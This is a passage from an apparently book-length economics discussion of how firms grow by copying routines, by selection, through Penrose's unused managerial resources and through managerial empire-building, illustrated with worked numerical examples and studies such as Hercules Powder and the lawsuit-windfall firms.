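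Jensen told BYU that there was a reason behind each of the plan's 335 steps, but that nobody knew for certain which ones were important. A licensee who carried them out in order was using an amortized strategy. The plan was also unusual because it was a routine for recruiting franchisees and opening shops, so its direct output was growth. This makes it closer to a habit of gaining resources than anything in the card game experiments. Even so, somebody at headquarters wrote the plan to make networks grow, and the licensees bought it for the same reason. They all had growth in mind, but they knew much less about which steps would produce it.

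Copying without understanding can also be a reasoned choice. The Canadian licensee followed the plan even though he disagreed with it, apparently because he trusted its record in the United States more than his own untested ideas.

The decision to grow could still become habitual. Winter notes that some routines become defaults, which people carry out unless someone explicitly decides otherwise. A bank with a training college for newly acquired managers can make its next acquisition more easily. After enough acquisitions, growth might become the default, and an executive would have to justify stopping more than continuing. The accounts of Banc One don't show that this happened there, and they discuss its executives' intentions at length.

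### What brings copying to an end

Imitators are the most obvious limit, and how quickly they catch up depends on how complex the business is. Rivkin (2001), in another paper called *Reproducing Knowledge*, simulated a race between a firm copying its own strategy and rivals trying to imitate it. According to Bengtsson and Lindkvist's summary, rivals soon caught up when the strategy was simple. If it was very complex, small errors ruined the firm's own copies as well as the imitations. The original firm had a lasting advantage at moderate complexity, where it could correct its mistakes by consulting the template, which rivals lacked.

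A chain can run out of demand even if no rival appears. Suppose each of its restaurants sells 100,000 meals a year, a meal costs 8 dollars to provide, and each new restaurant lowers the price customers will pay for a meal by 20 cents.

| Restaurants | Price of a meal | Yearly surplus over cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $18 | $10 million |
| 20 | $16 | $16 million |
| 30 | $14 | $18 million |
| 40 | $12 | $16 million |
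| 60 | $8 | $0 |

Before counting setup and training costs, the owner wants to grow as fast as trained staff allow until the chain has 30 restaurants. Beyond that, another restaurant lowers meal prices so much that the chain loses more on its other meals than the new restaurant's sales are worth. If setup and training cost 150,000 dollars a year per restaurant, the best number is 26. If the chain has 30 restaurants and imitators open another 30, the price of a meal falls to 8 dollars and the surplus disappears.

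Winter used a similar analysis to separate two sources of profit that are easy to confuse when looking at profits alone. A young chain earns high profits because trained teams are scarce, and it is trying to end that scarcity as fast as it can. A mature chain without imitators may earn part of its profit by serving fewer meals than it could, even though customers would pay more for the extra meals than they cost to provide.

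Other routines never spread beyond their first site. A resort can't copy its beach, and a factory crew may owe its results to a lucky sequence of events or unusually committed members. A method may also work only because it suits one town's raw materials and customers. Winter assumed that if a firm can't copy its own routine, its rivals can't either, since they know less about it. Such a firm could stay profitable for decades without growing.

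When a new setting differs enough from the old one, an exact copy of a routine may not suit it, and waiting for the routine to evolve may not help either. Gupta, Hoopes and Knott argue in *Redesigning routines for replication* that a firm then has to redesign the routine before introducing it, though the redesign they studied failed.

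## Does competition favor routines that make firms grow?

A firm that can't copy its own routine may stay small for decades while rivals whose routines are easier to copy expand. Eventually most of the industry works the rivals' way, even if no manager ever compared the two methods. In this process, called selection, a routine becomes more common because the organizations that use it grow faster or last longer than others.

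### Survival without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists could do without the textbook assumption that firms choose whatever would maximize profit. Managers who can't foresee the results of their choices can't know which choice that is. Selection still favors profitable firms, because those that make losses disappear, whatever the reasons behind their decisions.

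Suppose that thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an observer might think they planned well. If someone then moves the gas to another road, the drivers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveler has changed course.

The same reasoning applies to what businesspeople say about themselves. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully tells an interviewer that they haven't adjusted their workforce. Firms that happened to use less labor per machine now have lower costs than the others and are more likely to survive, so the industry's average use of labor still falls.

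Long survival is also weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the score is tied again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A century-old company might owe its age to luck too, and we can't judge how likely that is without knowing how many companies started.

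Alchian thought that managers of real firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, rather than acting at random. He saw customary markups and accounting ratios as rules that began as imitations of past success. Some managers copy badly and find something better by accident. In his account, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

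A firm can survive by making a profit, even if it doesn't make the largest profit possible. It can also beat its rivals without doing its best, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. The economist Milton Friedman nonetheless argued in 1953 that selection justifies treating firms as profit maximizers. Sidney Winter tested this argument in a doctoral dissertation, using simple models of an evolving industry. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Alchian had already pointed out one difficulty, that competition can't select the best method if no firm tries it.

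### One year in the Nelson and Winter model

Winter and Richard Nelson later built this kind of selection into models of whole industries, which they simulated on computers in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. Nelson (1995) describes a typical round in *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change*.

Each firm begins with some capital, such as machines, and a set of routines. Each year, its production routines set its output based on the previous year's market conditions. The combined output of all the firms sets the price, which together with each firm's costs determines its profit. The firm then expands or contracts according to an investment rule based on that profit. It may also search for a better method, either through its own research or by looking at competitors, and chance affects what it finds. In versions that follow Simon's idea of satisficing, it searches only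 when profits fall below an acceptable level.

Two hypothetical furniture makers, Ash and Birch, have 100 machines each. A machine costs 20,000 dollars to buy, and one in ten wears out every year. Running a machine for a year costs Ash 8,000 dollars and Birch 10,000. Customers spend 2.4 million dollars a year on furniture no matter how much is made, so with 200 machines in use, each machine brings in 12,000 dollars a year.

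That leaves Ash with 4,000 dollars per machine and Birch with 2,000. Both follow the rule of spending all of it on new machines. Ash buys 20, loses 10 to wear and ends up with 110. Birch buys 10, loses 10 and stays at 100.

| Year | Sales per machine | Ash's machines | Birch's machines | Ash's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | $11,430 | 110 | 100 | 52% |
| 3 | $11,160 | 118 | 97 | 55% |
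| 4 | $11,020 | 125 | 93 | 57% |

Ash's growth pushes prices down, and from the second year Birch can't afford to replace all the machines it loses. If Birch's managers consider anything under 1,500 dollars per machine unacceptable, they start looking for a new method that year. They might copy Ash's method, find a better one or find nothing. If they find nothing, Ash ends up with the whole market and 240 machines, each bringing in 10,000 dollars, just enough to run and replace it. Ash's cheaper method and its rule about what to do with the money are enough to drive Birch out, even if Ash's managers never planned to.

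### When the less profitable firm wins

In that example, the more profitable firm also grows faster because both firms reinvest everything. If Ash's owners instead take three-quarters of the surplus as dividends, they collect 300,000 dollars in the first year, and Ash buys only 5 machines to replace the 10 that wear out. Ash then has 95 machines, while the less efficient Birch still has 100.

To keep its size, a firm has to spend 2,000 dollars a year per machine on replacements. If $c$ is the yearly cost of running a machine and $b$ is the share of the surplus that the firm reinvests, it can hold its size when each machine brings in

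$$P = c + \frac{2000}{b}.$$

This comes to 16,000 dollars for Ash (8,000 + 8,000) and 12,000 dollars for Birch (10,000 + 2,000). Birch can therefore survive at prices that make Ash shrink. If neither firm changes its rule, Birch eventually takes the market, though its owners never receive a dividend.

Selection for profit therefore differs from selection for growth. Profit supplies the money for growth, but a routine spreads when the firm using it grows, and a firm can grow quickly by reinvesting money that its owners would rather receive. If the owners could earn 10 percent elsewhere, a dollar that the firm invests to earn 8 cents a year forever is worth only 80 cents to them.

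Such a routine can spread as long as the firm covers its costs, or finds someone else to cover them, and its owners can't or don't stop the expansion. The firm's rivals must also fail to use their advantages. When Ash reinvested its whole surplus, Birch gained no advantage from doing the same. If Ash's owners noticed their firm's decline and cut their dividends from three-quarters of the surplus to a quarter, Ash would start winning again.

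The restaurant chain in the previous section could also grow too large. If it kept opening five restaurants a year out of habit, it could go from 30, its most profitable size before setup costs, to 40 in two years. The extra ten would cost its owners 2 million dollars a year. The chain would still be profitable, so it would pass Alchian's test, and the habit would guide a chain of 40 restaurants instead of 30.

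### How fast a routine can take over

The replicator equation, which biologists and economists use to track competing types, describes the speed of this process. Let $x_i$ be the share of an industry's capacity that uses routine $i$, and $g_i$ the growth rate of the firms that use it. Then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(g_i - \bar g), \qquad \bar g = \sum_j x_j g_j,$$

where $\bar g$ is the growth rate of the industry as a whole. A routine gains share when its users grow faster than the average. For growth that compounds once a year, next year's share is $x_i(1 + g_i)/(1 + \bar g)$.

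Suppose that firms with 5 percent of the industry's capacity use a routine that lets them grow 12 percent a year, while the rest grow 4 percent. The industry grows 4.4 percent in the first year, and the routine's share of capacity rises only slightly, to 0.05 × 1.12/1.044, or 5.36 percent.

| Year | Share using the routine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 19% |
| 30 | 33% |
| 40 | 50% |
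| 60 | 82% |

The ratio of users to non-users starts at 1 to 19 and grows by a factor of 1.12/1.04 each year, so it reaches 1 to 1 after $\ln 19/\ln(1.12/1.04) \approx 39.7$ years. By then the industry would be about nine times its original size, and few markets would grow that much. The shares would follow the same path in a flatter market, for example if users grew 3.4 percent a year while the rest shrank by 4 percent.

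Forty years is a long time for a growth advantage to last, but the routine would spread much faster if firms also copied it. If firms with 2 percent of the remaining capacity adopted it each year, it would reach half the industry in about sixteen years. By then, much of its spread would come from managers deciding to copy a competitor, which takes more foresight than choosing at random, as in the example of the roads out of Chicago.

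### Are routines anything like genes?

Nelson and Winter's comparison of routines to genes is loose. Nelson notes that firms can change their routines, while an animal cannot change its genes, and that firms have no natural life span or size. To see whether a routine is spreading, we therefore have to measure the size of the firms that use it, not just count them.

In *Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?*, the management scholar Nicolai Foss (2006) asks whether such a theory needs routines. The theory requires firms to adjust slowly and grow at different rates. Routines can make a firm slow to adjust, but so can deadlocked factions or biased managers. In *Organizational Routines*, Felin and Foss (2004) argue that theorists describe routines as properties of the whole organization without explaining how they arise from what individuals think and do.

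In the comments on Foss's post, Brayden King replied that routines are the main reason firms stay on their old paths. He cited McDonald's, which keeps its product consistent despite high staff turnover. Peter Klein asked how anyone could test this. To measure the value of a brand, a researcher could imagine replacing the whole workforce and keeping the name. But replacing everyone would also destroy the routines, so the same test can't separate the routines from the people.

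Gradual turnover avoids part of Klein's problem, because newcomers can learn from those who remain. If a restaurant still works the same way after its last original employee has left, no individual's habits can fully explain the continuity, though a manual or the kitchen's layout might. But Foss is right about the arithmetic. The replicator equation contains only growth rates, so it would apply equally well if firms grew faster because they owned richer mines. A firm's growth is evidence for a growth-producing routine only if someone can show that the routine caused it.

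Another objection, about copying, comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), whose *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* argues that competition between replicators isn't enough to produce complex adaptations. He starts from Price's equation, which in its simplest form sets the change in a trait's average equal to the trait's covariance with relative fitness. For the routine above, this gives 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.08/1.044, or 0.36 percentage points in the first year, the same as the replicator equation, but the gains accumulate only if the trait lasts.

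Yudkowsky argues that corporations pass on their traits poorly because much of a company's character comes from its top officers, who can't be duplicated when it spins off a new firm. DNA has about one error per hundred million bases in each generation, which is accurate enough for a gene with a 3 percent advantage to spread over 768 generations. Other genes can then build on it. Even with perfect copying, corporations would have had only about ten generations. Yudkowsky concludes that people design the complicated features of companies, and that bankruptcy merely removes some of the failures.

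This is a strong argument against expecting selection to produce something like the 335-step franchise plan, but a weaker one against expecting it to favor simple growth routines. One commenter on the post pointed out that a single round of selection can have dramatic results without producing anything complex, and another noted that firms can copy ideas without having offspring. Birch's rule, "reinvest everything," is a simple routine of this kind, and Birch spread it by growing.

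Firms still have to copy the routine accurately enough to keep it as they grow. Suppose that each year its users lose the routine in part of their capacity, perhaps because a new manager drops it. If they lose it in 3 percent of their capacity a year, the routine in the example above stops spreading at 58 percent of the industry. If the loss exceeds about 7 percent a year, its users' growth can't make up for it, and the routine dies out. These limits assume that no other firms copy the routine.

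Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, defend the comparison with genes by defining replication more carefully. They adopt four conditions: the original helps cause the copy, the copy resembles the original in relevant ways, the information that makes them alike comes from the original, and one thing becomes two. They argue that habits meet all four. One person acts out of habit, others imitate or conform, and they eventually acquire the habit through repetition. Their behavior has to match, but what happens in their brains doesn't. People can therefore pass on changes they have made to a habit, whereas genes don't carry what an animal learns.

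Hodgson and Knudsen treat routines as replicators too, and the firm as their "interactor", the unit that deals with its surroundings as a whole, so its success or failure determines what happens to the routines inside it. This answers the complaint that routines can't replicate in any precise sense, but leaves open Yudkowsky's question about accuracy, because a process can meet all four conditions and still lose 10 percent of its copies a year. The franchise outlets in the previous section copied routines fairly accurately, but under a contract and with inspectors.

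### Growth of firms or change within them?

Nelson describes two ways in which better techniques replace worse ones: the firms that use them grow, and other firms adopt them. Economists can estimate how much each contributes to productivity growth by following individual factories and shops. *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001), by Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan, does this for US manufacturing from 1977 to 1987. Improvements inside continuing plants accounted for about half of the growth in productivity, and the replacement of closing plants by new ones for about a quarter. Most of the rest came from plants that gained market share while becoming more productive. A different method of dividing up the same growth raised the share from improvements inside continuing plants to about two-thirds.

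In a 2006 study of retailing in the 1990s, by contrast, the same economists found that nearly all the growth in labor productivity came from productive new stores replacing much less productive ones that closed. Many of the new stores belonged to large national chains, and many of those that closed were single-store businesses. This is what we would expect if chains grow by copying a good routine that small shops rarely manage to adopt. But the chains' managers chose to open those stores, so the chains' growth is not evidence that selection works without planning.

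Both studies measure productivity, so they show more about selection for efficiency than about selection for growth itself. A routine like Birch's could spread without improving productivity. Growth can also make a firm more efficient later. Nelson cites studies of many industries that began with numerous small firms and ended with a few large ones. One explanation, from the economist Steven Klepper, is that larger firms spend more on improving production because they can apply each improvement to more output. A firm that grew faster than its owners wanted might therefore end up with the lowest costs. In most of the models Nelson surveys, early luck also influences which firms survive.

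All of this applies to firms that depend on sales for their income. Nelson warns that the model fits medical care and defense poorly, because professional judgment and politics largely decide what succeeds there. A city parks department has no profits to reinvest and can't take customers from the fire department, so this kind of selection can't spread the parks department's habit of asking for more money.

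## Why do unused managerial resources push firms to expand?

Alchian could explain which firms survive without considering what their managers were thinking. Edith Penrose, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, thought this left out the main cause of growth. *Edith T. Penrose* (Pattit, Pattit and Spender, 2024) recounts how in 1952 she criticized Alchian and other economists who used biological models for leaving no room for human decisions. She offered no theory of her own until *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), which explains why people who already run a successful firm keep finding reasons to enlarge it, and why they can't enlarge it as fast as they might like.

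The economics Penrose had learned did little to explain why firms expand. In a passage that Pitelis (2009) quotes in *Edith Penrose's 'The Theory of the Growth of the Firm' Fifty Years*, she complained that growth in the standard theory meant only a larger output of the same products. A firm's best size was the one with the lowest average cost, and a firm that had reached it had no reason to grow. Penrose instead treated a firm as a pool of resources under one management. If the market for one product is too small to employ all of those resources, managers can use the rest to make something else.

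### Why something is always left over

Penrose distinguished resources from the services they yield. A truck is a resource, and delivering paint and delivering timber are two of the services it can provide. Similarly, a chemist who tests explosives may also know how to make lacquer. Langlois (2024) explains in *Edith Penrose* that a firm usually has to acquire a whole bundle of services even if it wants only one. What the firm gets from the bundle depends on the people who use it and what they learn as they do, so two firms with identical equipment can end up in different businesses.

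Resources also come in indivisible units. Suppose a lemonade plant uses filling machines that each handle 600 crates a day, labeling machines that handle 400, and trucks that carry 900. To make 600 crates, it needs one filling machine, two labeling machines and one truck, which leaves a quarter of its labeling capacity and a third of its truck capacity unused. The plant uses all its equipment fully only when output is a multiple of 600, 400 and 900, and the smallest such output is 3,600 crates a day. If each supervisor can oversee 700 crates a day, the smallest output that also uses supervisors fully is 25,200. The more kinds of resources a firm uses, the larger it would have to be to use them all fully, so in practice it always has some to spare.

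A firm can rent out a truck on the days it doesn't need it, but renting out a third of a manager's time is much harder. Much of what an experienced manager knows is specific to the firm, such as which supplier delivers late and which foreman to call when a machine jams. That knowledge is worth more inside the firm than outside it, so managers who want to profit from it have to find more for the firm to do.

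### How experience frees managers

When the lemonade company opens a second plant, its managers spend months choosing suppliers, hiring staff and dealing with breakdowns. A year later, the staff know how to handle a jammed machine and seldom need to call anyone. Tan and Mahoney (2007) describe this in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* as routines taking over work that managers used to do. The managers have also become better at their jobs, so the firm has more managerial capacity than when it began the project.

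In *A Note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)*, Pitelis (2007) points out that a firm can put unused managers to work on something new at almost no extra cost, because it already employs them. A rival that had to hire managers for the same venture would pay their full salaries.

The new venture then creates spare capacity of its own. Suppose the company's free managers decide to sell fruit syrup to restaurants. They need a laboratory, which also can't be bought in part, and the syrup business uses it only two days a week. Someone soon asks what else the laboratory could do. Langlois compares the process to assembling a jigsaw puzzle, in which each new piece leaves an edge for another piece to fit. The business historian Alfred Chandler saw the same pattern in large American companies. He wrote in 1977 that their units rarely all ran at the same speed and capacity, and that this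 imbalance constantly pushed the companies to grow.

### The Penrose effect

Spare managers make expansion cheap, but Penrose argued that a firm cannot grow as fast as it likes by hiring more of them. New managers, like the staff of a chain's new shop, first have to learn from people who already know the work. Kor and Mahoney (2004), in *Edith Penrose's (1959) Contributions to the Resource-based View of Strategic Management*, quote her remark that "experience itself can never be transmitted." The existing managers therefore have to plan the expansion, run the current business and train the newcomers all at once.

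This limit on the rate of growth is now called the Penrose effect. It doesn't limit a firm's eventual size, because one year's new managers can train the next year's. It depends on managers needing time to learn and on nobody being able to copy them, conditions that may not hold for AI systems.

Let $M$ be the number of experienced managers, $N$ the number the firm needs for its current work, and $c$ the number it needs for each percentage point of growth, including the time they spend training others. The fastest the firm can grow in a year without neglecting its current work, in percent, is

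$$g_{\max} = \frac{M - N}{c}.$$

Suppose a firm has 100 managers, needs 80 for its current work, and has to assign 4 to each percentage point of growth. It has 20 managers free, so it can grow by at most 5 percent. If it does, and experience then cuts the number of managers it needs per unit of output by a tenth, its work will take 80 × 1.05 × 0.9, or about 76 managers. That leaves about 24 free, not counting any newcomers who have finished their training.

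| Situation | Managers on current work | Managers free | Highest growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 5% |
| After growing 5%, without learning | 84 | 16 | 4% |
| After growing 5%, with learning | 76 | 24 | 6% |

Each expansion uses up some of the firm's spare managerial capacity, and growth would slow as that capacity ran out if managers did not learn. Their learning frees more capacity than the expansion uses, so the firm ends the year larger and with more idle managers than before.

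Suppose instead that the firm tries to grow by 8 percent in the first year. This takes 32 managers, which leaves 68 to do the work of 80. If they are too busy to develop better procedures, the firm needs 86 managers for its current work the next year, and it can grow by only 3.4 percent. After two years it is about as large as the more patient firm, which grew by 5 percent and then 6. But even if neither firm learned anything in the second year, it has only 11 managers free, while the patient firm has 20.

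### The Hercules Powder Company

Penrose spent six weeks inside the Hercules Powder Company, a chemical company, in the summer of 1954. *The Growth of the Firm* (Penrose, 1960) explains that she meant to include her account of it in her book, but left it out to save space and published it separately. Hercules was one of the companies formed after federal courts broke up DuPont, which had a near monopoly on explosives in the United States, in 1912. It started out in 1913 with a thousand employees and nine plants, and made only explosives.

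When the First World War ended, demand for explosives collapsed, and Hercules had far more equipment, staff and money than the business could use. In 1919 it set up a research department to look for other products. The company already made nitrocellulose for gunpowder, and a soluble form proved useful in lacquer, especially for cars. Between 1918 and 1944, its yearly output of the soluble form rose from 100,000 pounds to 28 million, and the price fell from 75 to 33 cents a pound.

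The research department also suggested extracting rosin and turpentine from old pine stumps, which would use the company's knowledge of organic chemistry and require dynamite to blast out the stumps. Managers expected wartime logging to make rosin from living trees scarce. But the trees grew back, prices fell, and the business lost money for many years. Hercules nearly gave it up before its chemists learned to turn the rosin into materials for paint and varnish. Spare capacity had given managers a reason to look for new business but had not improved their forecasts.

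Hercules's 1956 purchase of the Huron Milling Company fits the theory most closely. Hercules had a plant in Virginia that processed the fuzz left on cotton seeds, and for several years there hadn't been enough fuzz to keep its staff busy. Managers looked for something to absorb what Penrose called their "unused services". They bought Huron, a small family firm that made food ingredients from wheat, and had the Virginia department run it.

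Spare staff could also keep a poor business going. Hercules sold casein, a milk product used in making paper, for about twenty years. When imports became cheaper, the company tried to develop a chemical substitute, partly because it wanted to keep using its sales staff. It stopped selling casein in 1953, after many years of unsatisfactory results.

By 1956, Hercules had 11,365 employees, an average growth of nearly 6 percent a year. Its executives disagreed about why it hadn't grown faster. Many junior executives blamed its reluctance to raise outside money. One senior executive said that good opportunities were scarce and that the staff could have done a great deal more, while another said, "Give us the men, and we will do the job."

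Penrose concluded that Hercules had probably rarely made full use of its managers and that its administration could have expanded much more quickly. In her view, the company grew slowly because its managers were unwilling to enter unfamiliar fields and had to build up experience in a new field before they trusted it. She still attributed this limit to the firm's existing managers. This makes the theory hard to test, since both busy managers and idle ones can explain slow growth. She also chose the case to illustrate her argument, so it shows how the process can work but not how common it is.

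### Do fast-growing firms slow down afterwards?

The simplest test is whether firms that grow unusually fast in one period grow more slowly in the next. In 2007, Tan and Mahoney described the earlier research as supportive but not robust. They cited two studies from the 1990s that found American firms grew faster through franchising than by opening their own outlets. This fits Penrose's theory, because a franchisee needs less attention from head office than a salaried shop manager does. But franchisees usually bring their own money, so a shortage of capital could produce the same result.

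Tan and Mahoney (2003) found that Japanese companies that had entered American industries generally did not sustain high employment growth for two periods in a row. Fast early growth was associated with slower later growth in industries that were highly unionized and global and relied heavily on knowledge that is hard to write down.

The general slowdown might have happened even if managers were plentiful, because young plants tend to grow faster than older ones. *Size and Growth of Japanese Plants* examined Japanese-owned plants in the United States. The average plant was three years old and had grown by 30 percent in three years, but the study's estimates imply growth of only 20 percent for a six-year-old plant.

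Tan and Mahoney's 2007 study compared companies at the same stage, using 118 investments by 92 Japanese manufacturers that entered American industries between 1978 and 1990. On average, the number of employees nearly tripled between the first and fourth years after entry, then grew by another 47 percent by the seventh. But companies that grew faster early on did not generally grow more slowly afterwards. The correlation was slightly positive (0.17), though too weak to rule out chance. This counts against the simplest version of the Penrose effect.

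The results fit the theory better once the researchers considered how easily each company could train new managers. Fast early growth was associated with slower growth later in companies that had sent few Japanese staff relative to the size of their first American operation, but it tended to continue in companies that had sent many. Fast growth was also more likely to continue in predictable markets and in companies that had operated for longer before entering the American industry. Tan and Mahoney suggest that older companies have more complete routines to copy, which save managers' time. Previous experience abroad made no clear difference.

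These results are only suggestive. Missing data reduced the sample from 324 investments to 118. When the researchers tested all four conditions together, the evidence on Japanese staff weakened, and the whole model explained only 27 percent of the variation in later growth. A parent company that sends many of its own people may also simply be more committed to expanding. Lucini Paioni et al. (2026) note in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* that researchers increasingly expect the strength of the effect to vary with factors such as how managers divide their attention and how easily a firm can move resources between uses.

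These studies test the limit on growth, and none measures how many managers had time to spare. The claim that idle managers push firms to expand therefore has much less statistical support than the claim that busy managers limit growth. The evidence for expansion comes mostly from company histories like those written by Penrose and Chandler.

### Spare capacity as comfort

The 24 free managers in the example could take longer lunches, hire assistants or hold more meetings instead of starting anything new. Cyert and March, whose theory of standard operating procedures appeared four years after Penrose's book, called spare resources "organizational slack", meaning the difference between the resources available to an organization and those it needs to keep going.

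Cyert and March saw a firm as a coalition of groups that want different things. Sales staff may want lower prices while the factory wants longer production runs, and when money is plentiful, managers can give both groups part of what they want. This slack makes conflicts less pressing and can also pay for projects that nobody would approve in a bad year. Cyert and March had expected struggling firms to innovate the most, since people search for solutions when they have problems. The evidence at the time didn't support this, and slack could explain why successful firms innovate too.

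Pitelis argues that this explains how a firm can afford to innovate but not why it would want to. A group with influence might ask for a nicer office instead of a new product. In Penrose's theory, managers want to put spare resources to profitable use, so the resources give them a reason to expand as well as the means. But she says almost nothing about conflict inside the firm, which makes it easier for her to assume that managers' spare time will go into growth.

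Pitelis suggests combining the two theories. Spare resources should lead to innovation when people inside the firm cooperate and its rivals compete hard, but managers are more likely to spend them on keeping the peace when people inside the firm are at odds and its rivals are weak. This seems plausible, but Pitelis supports it with company examples rather than a statistical test, and acknowledges that conflict and spare resources are hard to measure.

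### How much do managers have to plan?

Nobody at Hercules planned the cotton fuzz shortage that gave its Virginia staff free time. *Penrose's "unused services"* argues that managers tend to overlook spare capacity as it builds up.

Hercules looked for uses for the capacity more deliberately. It had a policy of regularly reviewing its resources and asking, "What have we got to offer?" During the Second World War, it developed a cellulose gum to replace a lubricant that had become unavailable. The gum had remarkable properties, but nobody knew what else American industry might use it for, so the company advertised in trade papers for ideas. Customers eventually used it in ice cream, toothpaste and oil-drilling mud, not all of which Hercules had foreseen.

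Penrose insisted that a firm's growth comes from "attempts of a particular group of human beings to do something" (quoted in Michie and Oughton, 2024, *Edith Penrose's influence on economic analysis, strategic management and political economy*). If managers didn't care about profit, the spare capacity in her theory would just be slack. Her theory is therefore poor evidence that firms can grow purely by habit.

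Habit still affects the process in two ways. Routines handle the current work, which gives managers time to plan the next expansion, and past experience limits the options they consider. Hercules's managers chose new businesses deliberately, but earlier decisions had largely determined their options. They began with chemistry they already knew rather than comparing every industry in the country, and they entered petrochemicals on a significant scale only long after it had become an important field.

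Penrose was less definite about who should benefit. She assumed that firms want higher total profits in the long run, partly "for the sake of the firm itself". She also assumed that managers tend to reinvest profits beyond the dividends shareholders expect in expanding the firm. This can make shareholders richer, but it can also give managers a larger firm to run at the shareholders' expense.

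## Do managers build empires at their owners' expense?

When managers reinvest profits instead of paying them out, they are mostly risking other people's money. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, cite a sample of large American companies in which 90 percent of chief executives owned less than 5 percent of their firm. An executive with so small a stake enjoys the prestige of running a larger company but bears little of the loss if the expansion fails.

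Three early theories of such empire-building disagreed about what managers want more of.

### Sales, growth or staff

William Baumol argued in 1959 that managers of large firms maximize sales revenue, as long as profits stay high enough to satisfy shareholders. Suppose a boat builder spends $20,000 on each boat and can sell 40 a year at $60,000 each. To sell more, it has to cut the price of every boat by $1,000 for each extra one.

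| Boats a year | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $60,000 | $2,400,000 | $1,600,000 |
| 45 | $55,000 | $2,475,000 | $1,575,000 |
| 50 | $50,000 | $2,500,000 | $1,500,000 |

The owners want 40 boats built because that number maximizes profit. If they complain only when profit falls below 1,575,000 dollars, a manager who cares about sales builds 45. Such a manager also responds differently to costs than one who maximizes profit. If the harbor starts charging a flat fee of 16,000 dollars a year, the profit maximizer still builds 40 boats, because the fee is the same at any output. The sales maximizer cuts output to 43 to keep profit from falling below the owners' minimum.

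Robin Marris proposed in 1964 that managers care about the firm's growth rate, but that fear of losing their jobs limits how far they pursue growth. If a firm keeps expanding into worse projects, its market value falls relative to its assets, until an outsider can profitably buy it and replace the managers. In the same year, Oliver Williamson argued that managers especially like spending on staff, perquisites and pet projects, so head office should grow in good years and shrink in bad ones.

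### Money with no good use inside the firm

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the financial economist Michael Jensen (not the Jensen who studied franchises) proposed the theory that most influenced later research. He defined free cash flow as the cash left over after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs, given what investors could earn elsewhere. Owners would want that money back, but managers have reasons to keep it, because a larger firm gives them more resources to control and their pay tends to rise with sales.

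Suppose a firm has 100 million dollars of free cash flow. Its owners could earn 8 percent on the money in investments of similar risk, but the manager puts it into a new division that earns 4 percent forever. In millions of dollars, the project's net present value, meaning its value to the owners minus its cost, is

$$\frac{4}{0.08} - 100 = -50.$$

The owners are 50 million dollars poorer, but the manager can truthfully report that the firm has more assets, more employees and an annual profit 4 million dollars higher.

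The manager loses very little. Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy found in 1990 that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth (recounted in Stulz, 2025, *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*). At that rate, the new division costs the chief executive about $162,500. If running a larger firm brings a raise of $30,000 a year, the raises exceed that loss within six years, before discounting.

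Jensen also cites Gordon Donaldson's study of twelve large American firms. Donaldson concluded that their managers were maximizing "corporate wealth", meaning the cash, credit and other purchasing power available to management. This is very close to power-seeking as defined earlier, because purchasing power is useful for almost any plan a manager might later adopt.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and then people used less oil. The companies had too many reserves and refineries but still earned a great deal from them. In 1984 the ten largest had cash flows of $48.5 billion. They kept exploring, although estimates valued what they found at 60 to 90 cents, and sometimes less, per dollar spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought an office equipment maker.

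Oil companies' share prices generally fell when they announced more exploration between 1975 and 1981, whereas other industrial firms' share prices generally rose when they announced investments. Investors evidently thought the oil companies were wasting money, but this doesn't show why managers spent it. Managers may have wanted larger companies, or they may have believed that oil prices would recover. Some of the spending could also have been habit, since oil companies had always explored for oil.

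### Eleven firms that won lawsuits

Firms usually get cash when their business prospects are good, so it is hard to tell whether they invest because they have money or because they have opportunities. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, looked for firms that got the money without the opportunities. They started with 110 companies involved in lawsuits in the 1980s and kept eleven that had won large sums over matters that no longer affected their business, such as a product they had stopped making. The median award, after taxes and legal fees, equaled 22 percent of the firm's assets. Investors valued the median firm's assets at only 52 cents for each dollar on its books, a sign that it had few good ways to invest.

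The median firm spent about as much on buying other businesses over the next few years as it had won, although managers acting for the owners would have handed back most of the money. It didn't raise its dividend, and its long-term debt went up. Its three top executives together received extra cash pay worth 16 percent of the award. DASA, a former maker of telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a credit collection business, and got rid of two of its three new ventures within two years.

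Blanchard and colleagues concluded that these managers wanted their firms to survive and stay independent, with themselves in charge. The managers don't seem to have wanted size for its own sake, since UNC Resources planned to discontinue businesses that made up over 65 percent of its assets, and San/Bar dismissed 45 percent of its employees. When firms bought back shares, they mostly bought from large outside shareholders who could have challenged the management. Three firms that made no significant acquisitions merged with other companies within three years. Large cash holdings attract buyers, so a manager who wants to stay independent may be safer buying a poor subsidiary than keeping the cash.

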